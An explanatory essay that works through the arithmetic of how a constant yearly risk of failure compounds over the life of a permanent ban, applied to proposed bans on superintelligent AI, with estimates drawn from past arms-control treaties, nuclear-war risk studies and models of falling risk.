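# How the yearly risk of failure compounds over the life of a permanent technology ban

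## The argument and its basic arithmetic

A permanent technology ban is a rule, enforced by states, that forbids anyone from ever developing a particular technology. The ban fails if anyone evades it even once. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% each year, a risk few people would worry about over a single year. After a century the ban is more likely than not to have failed, and after a thousand years there is almost no chance that it has survived. Critics of permanent bans conclude that any such ban will almost surely fail one day, so its supporters are choosing a delay whether they know it or not.

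The general claim is older than the current debate over AI. In an undated essay on The Technium, *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly wrote that "Prohibitions are in effect postponements." Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a specific technology in the last 1,000 years, counting only official bans by a nation, a religious group or a culture, and found about 40. Japan under the shoguns outlawed guns for a century, and Ming China outlawed ocean-going exploration ships for three. Few others lasted as long. But Kelly's chart of how long bans last includes only bans that have ended, so it can't show that all bans end. And a ban in one country, while neighboring countries keep using the technology, is a poor guide to a worldwide ban. The compounding argument rests on multiplication rather than on this history.

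The argument is now directed at proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would do this. Later the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a new Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

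*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty that shows what such a ban might contain. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any AI training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a ceiling that some models released by 2025 had already passed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. States would also forbid research that advances general AI. Existing models could stay in use, and the coalition could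 make exceptions for narrow tools, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the ceiling.

The proposals differ widely in duration. The Sanders bill calls for a permanent ban. The MIRI draft has "unlimited duration", but Scher and colleagues want it to last only until people can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of success in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research down, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

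Compounding matters most for a permanent ban, because the ban has to survive every future year. An indefinite ban has to last only until the work that would make lifting it safe is done, and a delay to 2040 has to last about fourteen years. Some of the strongest supporters of an AI ban concede the point about permanence, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who answer the question *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* with a flat no.

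### What counts as failure

Anyone estimating the yearly risk of failure first has to define failure, because the word could mean several quite different events that don't happen equally often.

A breach is one party's violation of the ban, such as a company training a model above the ceiling or a ministry hiding a cluster of chips. The MIRI draft provides for inspections at a day's notice, then sanctions, and as a last resort "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. If inspectors catch the violation and shut the project down, the ban is still working.

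Under the draft, a state can lawfully withdraw by giving 12 months' notice and giving up its large chip clusters, but the other members may still act against it afterwards. How much a withdrawal matters depends on who leaves. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and went on to test a bomb, but the treaty still has near-universal membership. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, between Washington and Moscow, ended after the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the terms either. An AI treaty might have as many members as the NPT and still depend on two of them, which would make it about as fragile as the missile treaty.

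A treaty can also lapse in law with little practical effect. In 1994 a new agreement replaced the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, but it kept the old rules and put the World Trade Organization in charge of them. A count of lapsed treaties would still include the 1947 agreement. Hollowing out is the opposite case, in which the treaty stays in force but protects less and less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling about threefold a year. If research continued at that pace, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would eventually permit the systems its drafters wanted to prevent, without any breach or withdrawal.

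Finally, somebody might build the forbidden system. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the NPT, which generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. That record is a fair success if the aim is to have few nuclear powers, but it includes several failures if the aim is to prevent any new ones.

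Here, a ban fails when it stops preventing the technology from existing. A breach that enforcers stop is therefore not a failure, and neither is a signatory's withdrawal if the rest of the regime can still prevent the technology. A ban can also fail without any withdrawals if its enforcement becomes too weak.

Counting breaches instead of failures makes a large difference to the numbers. In an invented example, each year there is a 5% chance of a serious breach, and enforcers stop nine in ten breaches before the culprit finishes. The chance of at least one serious breach over a century is then 99.4%. But the yearly chance of failure is only 0.5%, so the ban has a 61% chance of lasting the whole century. A critic who counts breaches and a defender who counts failures could agree on all these facts and still quote yearly risks that differ by a factor of ten.

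Failures also differ in whether anyone can undo them. Mathematicians call a state absorbing if a process that enters it never leaves, so a ban's failure is absorbing if nobody can restore the ban afterward. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asked what it would take for anything to last forever, whether a species, a civilization or the data on a hard drive, and defined survival so that whatever stops surviving never starts again.

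The assumption that a ban cannot resume once it fails fits some bans better than others. A Ming official who found a forbidden ship could burn it and keep enforcing the rule. Superintelligence seems to fit the assumption better, because Scher and colleagues fear that it could permanently disempower humanity, which could not then reimpose a ban. Still, a superintelligence built after two centuries of work on how to control it might turn out fine. Even if a ban is nearly certain to fail, concluding that disaster is nearly certain requires a further argument about what happens after the failure.

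### From a yearly risk to a survival probability

The calculation uses two terms from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance that the ban fails in the coming year, given that it has lasted so far. The survival probability, S(n), is the chance that the ban has not failed by the end of year n.

Write p₁ for the hazard rate in the first year, p₂ for the second, and so on. To last two years, the ban must get through the first, which has probability 1 − p₁, and then, having done that, get through the second, which has probability 1 − p₂. Multiplying these, and continuing in the same way, gives

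S(n) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This does not assume that the years are independent of one another. Each hazard rate already takes for granted that the ban has survived up to that point, so the product is exact, whatever the history. The real assumption comes in the next step, which sets every year's rate to the same number p:

S(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A ban can of course fail on any day of the year, so it is often handier to let time run continuously. Cut each year into m short intervals and give each one a failure chance of λ/m. The chance of getting through t years is (1 − λ/m) multiplied by itself mt times, and as the intervals shrink this approaches

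S(t) = e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. The yearly and continuous versions agree when λ = −ln(1 − p), and for small risks the two rates are almost the same number: a p of 1% corresponds to a λ of 1.005%.

The exponent λt is the cumulative risk, the sum of the hazard rates for every year. A ban's chance of survival depends only on this sum. A 1% yearly risk over 100 years and a 0.1% yearly risk over 1,000 years both add up to 1, so a ban has about a 37% chance of surviving in either case.

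The table applies this calculation to three constant yearly failure rates, which are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk to an AI ban.

| Hazard rate per year | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 95% chance of failing within 300 years, as the pessimists expect. At 0.01% a year, it has about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. Most people can't tell these two rates apart intuitively because both feel "very unlikely", so anyone who uses the argument has to say which rate they mean.

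If the yearly risk p is constant, the ban lasts 1/p years on average. This is the sum 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, where each term is the probability that the ban is still standing at the start of a given year. A 1% risk therefore gives a mean lifetime of 100 years, and a 0.1% risk gives 1,000. The mean somewhat overstates how long a typical ban lasts, because a few very long-lived cases pull it up and only about 37% of bans would reach it. The half-life, the time at which the survival probability drops to 50%, is shorter. It equals ln 2 divided by λ, or roughly 0.69/p, which is about 69, 693 and 6,931 years for the three rates in the table.

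*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), applies the same model to the rate at which AI agents fail at long tasks. Two of its results hold for anything with a constant hazard rate. First, doubling the duration squares the chance of success, which is why 61% at 50 years in the top row becomes 37% at 100. Second, the time over which one can expect 90% success is about a seventh of the half-life, and for 99% it is about a seventieth. A ban with a 1% yearly risk has a half-life of 69 years, so it has a 90% chance of lasting about ten years and a 99% chance of lasting about one.

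Ord also points out that under a constant failure rate, a ban's future risk doesn't depend on its age. A ban that had already lasted 300 years would be as likely to fail in the next 50 as one signed yesterday. This is true of radioactive atoms, but an institution trains inspectors, builds habits of compliance and perhaps grows complacent as it ages, so assuming a constant rate for a ban needs justification.

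The formula runs backwards too. If someone wants a survival probability of S over n years, the constant yearly risk they can afford is

p = 1 − S^(1/n)

If the yearly risk of failure is constant, a ban with a 90% chance of lasting a century must have a yearly risk of no more than about 0.1%, or one in 950. A 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years requires a yearly risk of no more than about 0.01%, or one in 9,500, and a 99% chance requires no more than about one in 100,000. Even a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years requires a yearly risk below 0.07%. Anyone who assumes constant risk and is 90% confident that a ban will last 1,000 years is committed to a mean lifetime of more than 9,000 years.

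### Where the near-certainty comes from

Eubanks correctly observes that if a ban has any constant yearly chance of failure, however small, its probability of lasting forever is zero. This is the mathematical basis for the claim that a permanent ban will almost surely fail. But the argument can't guide policy this century, because it treats all yearly risks alike, even though they lead to failure on very different timescales. Failure becomes 99% likely after about 460 years if the yearly risk is 1%, about 4,600 years if it is 0.1%, and about 46,000 years if it is 0.01%.

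Even the long-run conclusion depends on three premises about the ban and the world around it, each tested in the sections that follow.

The first assumption is that the hazard rate stays constant, or at least never falls below some fixed level above zero, called a risk floor. A floor is enough, because if the yearly risk never drops below f, the chance of lasting n years is at most (1 − f)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Eubanks's example is a giant comet. Living things can spread and diversify, but if there is a constant yearly chance of an impact that kills them all, they will not last forever. For an AI ban, the equivalent might be a war between great powers that ends inspections. Eubanks also shows that if the yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough, the chance of surviving forever can be well above zero. Some opponents of an indefinite AI pause instead expect the risk to rise as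 powerful AI gets cheaper to train.

The argument that a ban will almost certainly fail also depends on an unlimited horizon. A yearly risk that would doom a permanent ban may be tolerable over a finite period, depending on the stakes. At a 1% risk of failure each year, a ban that only had to last from 2026 to 2040 would have about an 87% chance of holding.

The remaining premise is that failure is permanent. If states can restore a ban after it collapses, the risk depends less on the chance that it has never failed than on how long the gaps last and whether anyone can finish a superintelligence during one. The MIRI draft takes a risk here because it leaves the world's AI chips running in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a state that broke the agreement might then need little time to build the forbidden system. They think that if the coalition scrapped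 the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others far longer to step in.

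## Estimating the yearly risk of failure

A ban's chance of lasting a century depends heavily on whether its yearly risk of failure is nearer to 0.1% or to 1%. No ban on superintelligence has ever been in force, so the risk has to be estimated by analogy. One can count how often earlier bans failed, work out which failure rates a long run without failure rules out, or ask people who have spent years thinking about a similar risk. These methods give estimates that differ by a factor of several hundred.

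### The record of past bans

The obvious way to estimate the yearly risk is to divide the number of failures by the years of exposure, meaning the years in which a failure could have happened. Six modern bans are reasonable comparisons.

| Ban | Start | Years to end of 2026 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1975 | 52 | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme from the start |
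| Chemical weapons | 1997 | 30 | Syria joined in 2013 and went on using them |
| Nuclear tests in air, space and water | 1963 | 63 | France and China never joined and kept testing in the air |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1970 | 57 | Four more states got the bomb |
| Landmines | 1999 | 28 | Five members gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving |
| Human germline editing (China's rule) | 2003 | 23 | A scientist produced gene-edited babies in 2018 |

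The landmine treaty's estimated failure rate depends heavily on the definition of failure. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbors of Russia, left the treaty because they decided they might need mines again. Counting their exit as one failure gives a rate of 3.6% a year, while counting it as five gives 18%. If failure means that the treaty has stopped restraining most of its members, the count is zero, because some 160 states are still in it.

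The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a similar spread. *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves, 2019) counts five nuclear-armed states when the treaty took effect in 1970 and nine after North Korea's first test in 2006. Four new nuclear states in 57 years is 7% a year. Only one of the four, North Korea, had ever been a member, so the rate for members getting the bomb is 1.8% a year. The treaty itself has not collapsed, so its observed rate of collapse is zero.

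If a single breakout counts as failure, as Scher and colleagues insist for superintelligence, all six bans failed, several of them on their first day. This is weaker evidence against a superintelligence ban than it may seem, because most of the six forbade things that some states already had, while nobody has built superintelligence. The closest match in the table is the ban on germline editing, which means changing an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. China had forbidden this in 2003, so the rule lasted 15 years, which suggests a risk of about 7% a year. But CRISPR, the cheap editing method that He used, dates only from 2012. Counted from then, the rule lasted six years and the rate is 17%.

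The later start seems right to me, or at least it is hard to defend counting years in which almost nobody could have broken the rule.

A ban on superintelligence signed today might run for years before anyone was able to break it, and those years would pass without a violation however weak the ban was. A single case can't establish a yearly rate of failure either. He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, went to prison, and editing babies did not become an ordinary medical service, so even this failure was not permanent.

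Counts also miss failures that nobody has discovered. The Soviet Union was one of the three official keepers of the biological weapons treaty, yet it employed tens of thousands of people in a program that violated the treaty. An anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Anyone counting failures in 1985 would therefore have recorded none in the treaty's first ten years.

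Without a complete list of bans, a historical rate mostly reflects the choice of cases. If failure means that a ban has stopped restraining most of the parties it binds, these six bans have run for a combined 253 years without a failure. But people think of these six partly because they lasted. Fewer remember the moratorium on nuclear tests that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958, which the Soviet Union broke in 1961. The 1899 Hague declaration against gas shells took effect in 1900 and collapsed in the First World War, after about 15 years. The Washington treaty limiting battleships lasted from 1923 to 1936. Adding these three brings the total to three failures in 284 years, or 1.1% a year. Other additions would lower the rate, such as the ozone treaty, which survived illegal production of a banned gas in China. Kelly's chart is biased toward failure because it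 covers only bans that ended.

### When nothing has failed yet

A record with no failures still carries some information, because a long clean run would be surprising if the yearly risk were high. Setting the chance of n clean years to 5% gives the highest yearly risk p that the record leaves standing at the usual 95% confidence level:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a ban has lasted 80 years without a failure, roughly the time since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war, the upper bound on its yearly risk of failure is about 3.7%. Dividing 3 by the number of years without a failure gives a quick approximation of this bound.

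The bound is weak. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) applied it to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* and could rule out only yearly risks above 8%. Stanford engineer Martin Hellman argued in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *How Confident Should a Nuclear Optimist Be* that 64 years without nuclear war justify 95% confidence in only about 21 more. His figure matches 64 divided by 3, the average wait for a war if the yearly risk is at the upper bound. It doesn't predict war within 21 years, because the same record is also compatible with a risk of practically zero.

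The bound is almost useless for a new ban. After ten years without a failure, it still allows a yearly risk of 26%. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a failure. So no one could prove from a ban's own record, within any period that matters to its signatories, that the ban is safe enough to last a thousand years.

An upper bound is also not a best guess. For that, people often use a rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Start by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean years, the high values have lost most of their plausibility, and the average of what remains is

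p = 1/(n + 2)

After 80 years without a failure, the rule gives a yearly risk of 1/82, or about 1.2%. It also implies that a ban with that record has even odds of lasting another 81 years. But when the record is short, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. For a new ban, n is zero and the rule gives a 50% chance of failure in the first year, or in the first month if one counts in months.

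A clean record may also be poor evidence of low risk if failure would have killed everyone. Imagine a thousand planets with a 5% yearly risk of extinction and a thousand with a 0.01% risk. After 80 years, about 17 of the dangerous planets and 992 of the safe ones still have inhabitants, all with clean records. A historian who reasons as a random survivor should conclude that their planet is probably safe, because most survivors live on safe ones. If the historian instead takes their own survival as given, a clean record was certain on either kind of planet, so it is no evidence of which kind they live on. Philosophers dispute which way of reasoning is correct. The problem is smaller for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors to record it. It is serious for a ban on superintelligence if those who fear extinction are right, because nobody would be left to record the failure.

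Near misses help in estimating the yearly risk of failure because people survive to study them. In his chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss. Sixty-six tosses had come up tails, meaning no war, but the coin had teetered on its edge during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. He uses the Concorde to show how such evidence can be used. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, but its tires had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of ordinary airliners' tires, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash that killed everyone aboard began with a burst tire and a ruptured tank. The equivalent for an AI ban would be a log of hidden chip clusters and illegal training runs, recording how far each got before inspectors stopped it.

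Reading such a log takes judgment. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war and sorts the routes to war into 14 scenarios. It doesn't give a probability, because that would have required "considerable guesswork". Historians disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. In some accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer refused to allow the launch. In others, the submarine was never close to firing.

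### What experts say about nuclear war

Nuclear war is the oldest case in which experts have tried to estimate the yearly risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. It could also end an AI ban's inspections, though it might destroy the chip factories that a violator would need.

In Hellman and Cerf (2021), *An existential discussion*, Hellman estimated the yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war to the nearest power of ten by ruling out 10% and 0.1%. He thought 10% was too high because the world had come through about 60 years of deterrence without such a war, and the chance of that at 10% a year is about 0.2%. He thought 0.1% was too low because it would mean that current policies could run for about 1,000 years before civilization's expected destruction. At the rate in his chapter, one Cuban missile crisis in 66 years, a thousand years would bring about 15 more such crises, and he thought it likely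 that at least one of them would end in nuclear war. That leaves 1% a year as the nearest power of ten, with a range from about 0.3% to 3%.

The arithmetic behind the upper bound is sound. The lower bound depends on how dangerous a Cuba-like crisis is, and people who lived through the Cuban crisis gave very different estimates. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. If such a crisis occurs once every 66 years and all other routes to war are ignored, Kennedy's odds imply a yearly risk of 0.5% to 0.8%, while Bundy's imply 0.015%, well below Hellman's lower bound. Hellman has some reason to side with Kennedy, because neither Kennedy nor Bundy knew at the time that the Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear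 weapons to repel an invasion.

Hellman treats the risk as constant only because nobody can predict when the next crisis will come. He thinks the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk in those 66 years. Vinton Cerf, the internet pioneer who wrote the other half of the exchange, thought numbers were unnecessary and easy to twist. He found the record of lucky escapes alarming enough without them.

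Barrett and colleagues estimated the risk of one route to war, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch in reply. In the American system, a signal from one type of sensor triggers a conference of officers to check it. Between 1977 and 1983 there were from 43 to 255 such conferences a year. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the attack, a higher-level conference follows. There were either two of these a year or none. The alarm might reach the president only after that second conference. The model multiplies the frequency of alarms by the chance that each later safeguard fails, and separates calm periods from crises. Where a safeguard had never failed, they started from Laplace's assumption that every failure probability is equally likely.

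In 10,000 runs of the model with different plausible inputs, the median risk was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. Under the assumption that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, that range became 0.001% to 5%. The paper advises putting less weight on particular values than on ranges and trends.

Graves checked the top of the first range, 7% a year, against history. A constant rate that high would have made nuclear war 99% likely within the 70 years after the first Soviet test, so the true rate is unlikely to have been 7% throughout. Only one run in twenty came out higher than 7%, so the absence of nuclear war lowers the top of the range without changing the bottom.

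Surveys give lower figures. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Spread evenly over the period, those are yearly risks of about 0.25% and 0.05%. Hellman's central figure is 20 times the superforecasters', even though his event should be rarer, since a full-scale nuclear war would almost certainly kill ten million people. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) combined history, surveys and forecasts to estimate a yearly risk of 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between those two countries. It warns that these figures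 are "deceptively precise".

There is some evidence that expert judgment is useful over such periods. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The paper also reports that people often make the mistake of giving nearly the same risk for 25 years as for five. A yearly rate calculated from someone's five-year answer can then be several times higher than one calculated from the same person's 25-year answer.

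Some famous nuclear forecasts have failed badly. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow declared it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years, as Mueller (2018) recounts in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*. The same year, John F. Kennedy predicted that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capability by the next election, but only five did. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the following year at 20%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that this risk would compound to 99% over twenty years if it stayed the same. Mueller, a political scientist, concludes that either humanity has been extraordinarily lucky or people have overstated the risks.

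Snow's failed prediction is evidence against very high yearly rates. If "certainty" means at least a 99% chance within ten years, he was committed to a yearly risk of about 37% or more. His failure is only weak evidence against Hellman's 1%, because at that rate a decade without a war had a 90% chance, and the 66 years since Snow spoke had about a 52% chance of passing without one. It also doesn't refute compounding, since Snow's arithmetic would have been fine with a smaller yearly risk. His case shows that an intelligent, well-informed person can be sincerely certain of a rate that is far too high, and people now estimating the risk to an AI ban have no better feedback than he had.

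### Building the rate from the parties

Another approach is to estimate the risk for each party and combine them. Suppose that twenty states could build superintelligence, that each has a 0.1% yearly chance of doing so despite the ban, and that their decisions are independent. The ban survives the year only if all twenty hold back, so the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 2%

That gives the ban a half-life of 35 years. Each state has a 90% chance of complying for a century, but the chance that all twenty do is about 14%.

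Independence is a strong assumption. If the twenty states instead all responded to the same events, and either all complied or all broke out together, the yearly risk would be just 0.1% and the half-life 693 years. The truth presumably lies somewhere between, as the landmine withdrawals suggest, since five countries left within months of each other because they feared the same neighbor. Partial correlation still leaves the risk far above 0.1%. If half of each state's risk comes from a shared cause and half from its own politics, the total is 0.05% plus twenty times 0.05%, or about 1%, and the half-life is only 66 years. A shared crisis that drives every state to break out also leaves nobody to enforce the ban.

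Averages across states can also mislead by hiding where the risk comes from. If nineteen states each have a 0.01% yearly chance of causing the ban to fail and one has a 2% chance, the total yearly risk is about 2.2%, nearly all of it from that one state. Making the other nineteen perfectly reliable would barely reduce the total. The parties that matter are therefore those able and at all inclined to build the technology. There may be far fewer of them than there are member states, or more if private companies can build it too. If each state's figure is its chance of breaching the ban rather than of causing it to fail, the figure first has to be multiplied by the chance that other states don't stop the breach.

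### Averaging over an uncertain rate

None of these methods determines the rate precisely, so an estimate should give a range of possible rates with a probability for each. Averaging those rates and putting the result into the survival formula gives the wrong answer for long periods.

Suppose, for illustration, that given the evidence, a ban's constant yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, the two extremes of the twenty-state example. The right method is to calculate the survival probability at each rate and then average the two results, because no ban in this example has the average rate of 1.05%.

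| Assumption | 10 years | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Risk of 2% | 82% | 13% | 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| Even odds of either: average the survival probabilities | 90% | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| Mistaken method: use the average rate of 1.05% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

The choice of method makes almost no difference over ten years, but over 500 years, using the average rate understates the chance of survival by a factor of about 60. A ban with a 2% yearly risk will very probably fail within the first century or two, so almost all the chance of surviving longer comes from the 0.1% case. The average rate still includes the 2% risk in later centuries, which only the sturdier ban is likely to reach.

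By the same reasoning, if the ban is still standing after 100 years, an observer should raise the probability that it is the sturdy kind from 50% to 87%, and lower the expected risk for the next year from 1.05% to about 0.34%. The estimate falls because the ban's survival is evidence that it was sturdy all along, not because the ban has improved.

This weakens the claim that a ban will almost surely fail within a few centuries, since someone who gives even odds to 2% a year and the lower rate can still give the ban a 30% chance of lasting 500 years. That chance depends on the odds given to the lower rate, and falls to 6% if those odds are only 10%. Over long horizons, the answer therefore depends mostly on how plausible a very low yearly risk is, which no record without failures could confirm over a realistic length of time.

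## How fast the risk must fall for a ban to last

Any constant yearly risk makes a ban's eventual failure certain, but a falling risk may not. The physicist Richard Garwin, who once put the chance of a nuclear explosion within a year at 20%, also calculated the effect of a falling risk. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year, and each year people cut it to 80% of the previous year's level, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening is only about 5%. The political scientist Joseph Nye quotes this calculation in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), in reply to people who think that repeated risk makes nuclear war a mathematical certainty.

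Defenders of a permanent AI ban can give the same reply, but it only works if the risk falls fast enough.

### The exact condition

The chance that a ban never fails is the survival formula continued without end:

P = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

A single year of certain failure would make P, the chance that the ban lasts forever, zero. If every year's risk is below 100%, P is above zero exactly when the cumulative risk, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, is finite. An endless sum of positive numbers can be finite. For example, the running total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … approaches 1 but never passes it.

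To prove this, start with the case where the cumulative risk grows without limit. For any number x, 1 − x is at most e^(−x). Applying this to every year gives

S(n) ≤ e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ))

As the sum grows, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the ban eventually fails with probability 1.

Now suppose the cumulative risk is finite. Then after some year N, the remaining risks add up to less than a half. The chance of failing in at least one of several years is never more than the sum of the yearly risks. (For two years with risks a and b, the chance of survival is (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b.) So a ban that reaches year N has at least a 50% chance of never failing after that. Its chance of reaching year N is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. P is the product of these two chances, so it is positive too.

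It follows that a risk can fall forever and still doom the ban. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) considers a series of hazards with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first n of them is

(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × (n/(n + 1)) = 1/(n + 1)

which goes to zero, even though the hazards do too.

Laplace's rule gives these same yearly risks for a new ban as years pass without a failure. Someone who uses the rule becomes more confident in the ban every year it holds, yet remains certain that it will fail one day, because the rule assumes that the risk is constant, and a ban with any constant risk above zero eventually fails.

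The condition also matters for what Toby Ord calls existential security, a state in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. According to *What is existential security*, this requires a yearly risk that either trends downwards indefinitely or is extremely low and roughly stable. But a downward trend can be too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner's model of growth and risk needs safety research to cut risk exponentially and "fast", according to a comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*.

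### Cutting the risk by the same share every year

*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) models the yearly risk of nuclear war as a starting probability that can fall each year. If the risk falls by the same proportion every year, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting probability. That probability goes to 1 if the yearly risk doesn't fall, or if the proportion by which it falls each year itself decreases at a constant rate.

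The first result follows from a short calculation. Let b be the factor by which the risk shrinks each year, so that b = 0.97 means a fall of 3%. The cumulative risk is then p₁ × (1 + b + b² + …). Call the sum in brackets G. Multiplying G by b gives the same sum without its first term, so bG = G − 1, and therefore

G = 1/(1 − b)

Eubanks calls this number the "years at risk". It is how many years at the starting risk would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future at the falling risk. If b is 0.6, for example, lasting forever is exactly as likely as lasting 2.5 years with no improvement. The chance that the ban never fails is

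P = (1 − p₁)^(1/(1 − b))

Eubanks applies b to the logarithm of each year's survival probability, which makes this formula exact. For small risks, doing so is almost the same as applying b to the risk itself.

Garwin's example has five years at risk. A ban whose yearly risk of failure starts at 1% and falls by 3% of its current level each year has about 33 years at risk and a 72% chance of lasting forever. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the ban has 100 years at risk and a 37% chance. The table gives illustrative chances of never failing for other starting risks and rates of decline.

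| Starting risk | Falls 10% a year | Falls 3% a year | Falls 1% a year | Falls 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 51% | 13% | under 0.001% |
| 1% | 90% | 72% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

Avenhaus and colleagues emphasize the reduction factor over the starting probability. If the risk does not fall over time, even a tiny starting risk makes eventual failure certain. If it falls by a fixed percentage each year, the cumulative risk is the starting risk divided by that percentage, so halving the starting risk does as much good as doubling the yearly cut.

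This is why a single reform, however large, can't make a ban permanent. In *Nuclear War*, an essay from the 1980s, Hellman compares deterrence to Russian roulette. A player who swaps a six-chambered revolver for one with 600 chambers can expect to live a hundred times as long, but will still die if they keep playing. Hellman thought that halving the world's 50,000 nuclear weapons would still leave nuclear war inevitable. If a treaty reform halved the yearly risk of an AI ban's failure and the risk then fell no further, the ban's expected life would double. That is well worth having, but the ban would still eventually fail.

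Repeated cuts can keep war from becoming inevitable, even if the risk never reaches zero. Nye describes opponents of nuclear weapons as arguing that it would never reach zero even if people cut it by half every year. But with those cuts, the yearly risks would add up to only twice the first year's risk. If the risk started at 1%, the chance of war over all time would be about 2%.

When the risk falls by the same percentage each year, most of the danger comes early. If a ban's yearly risk of failure starts at 1% and falls by 3% a year, nearly four-fifths of its total risk comes in the first 50 years. If the ban lasts a century, it has about a 98% chance of never failing.

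In this model, after falling by 3% a year for 500 years, the yearly risk would be about one in 400 million. That would have to include the risk from wars, coups, corrupt inspectors and inventions that nobody has thought of yet. It is hard to believe that any human institution could be that reliable, and even harder to see how anyone could confirm it.

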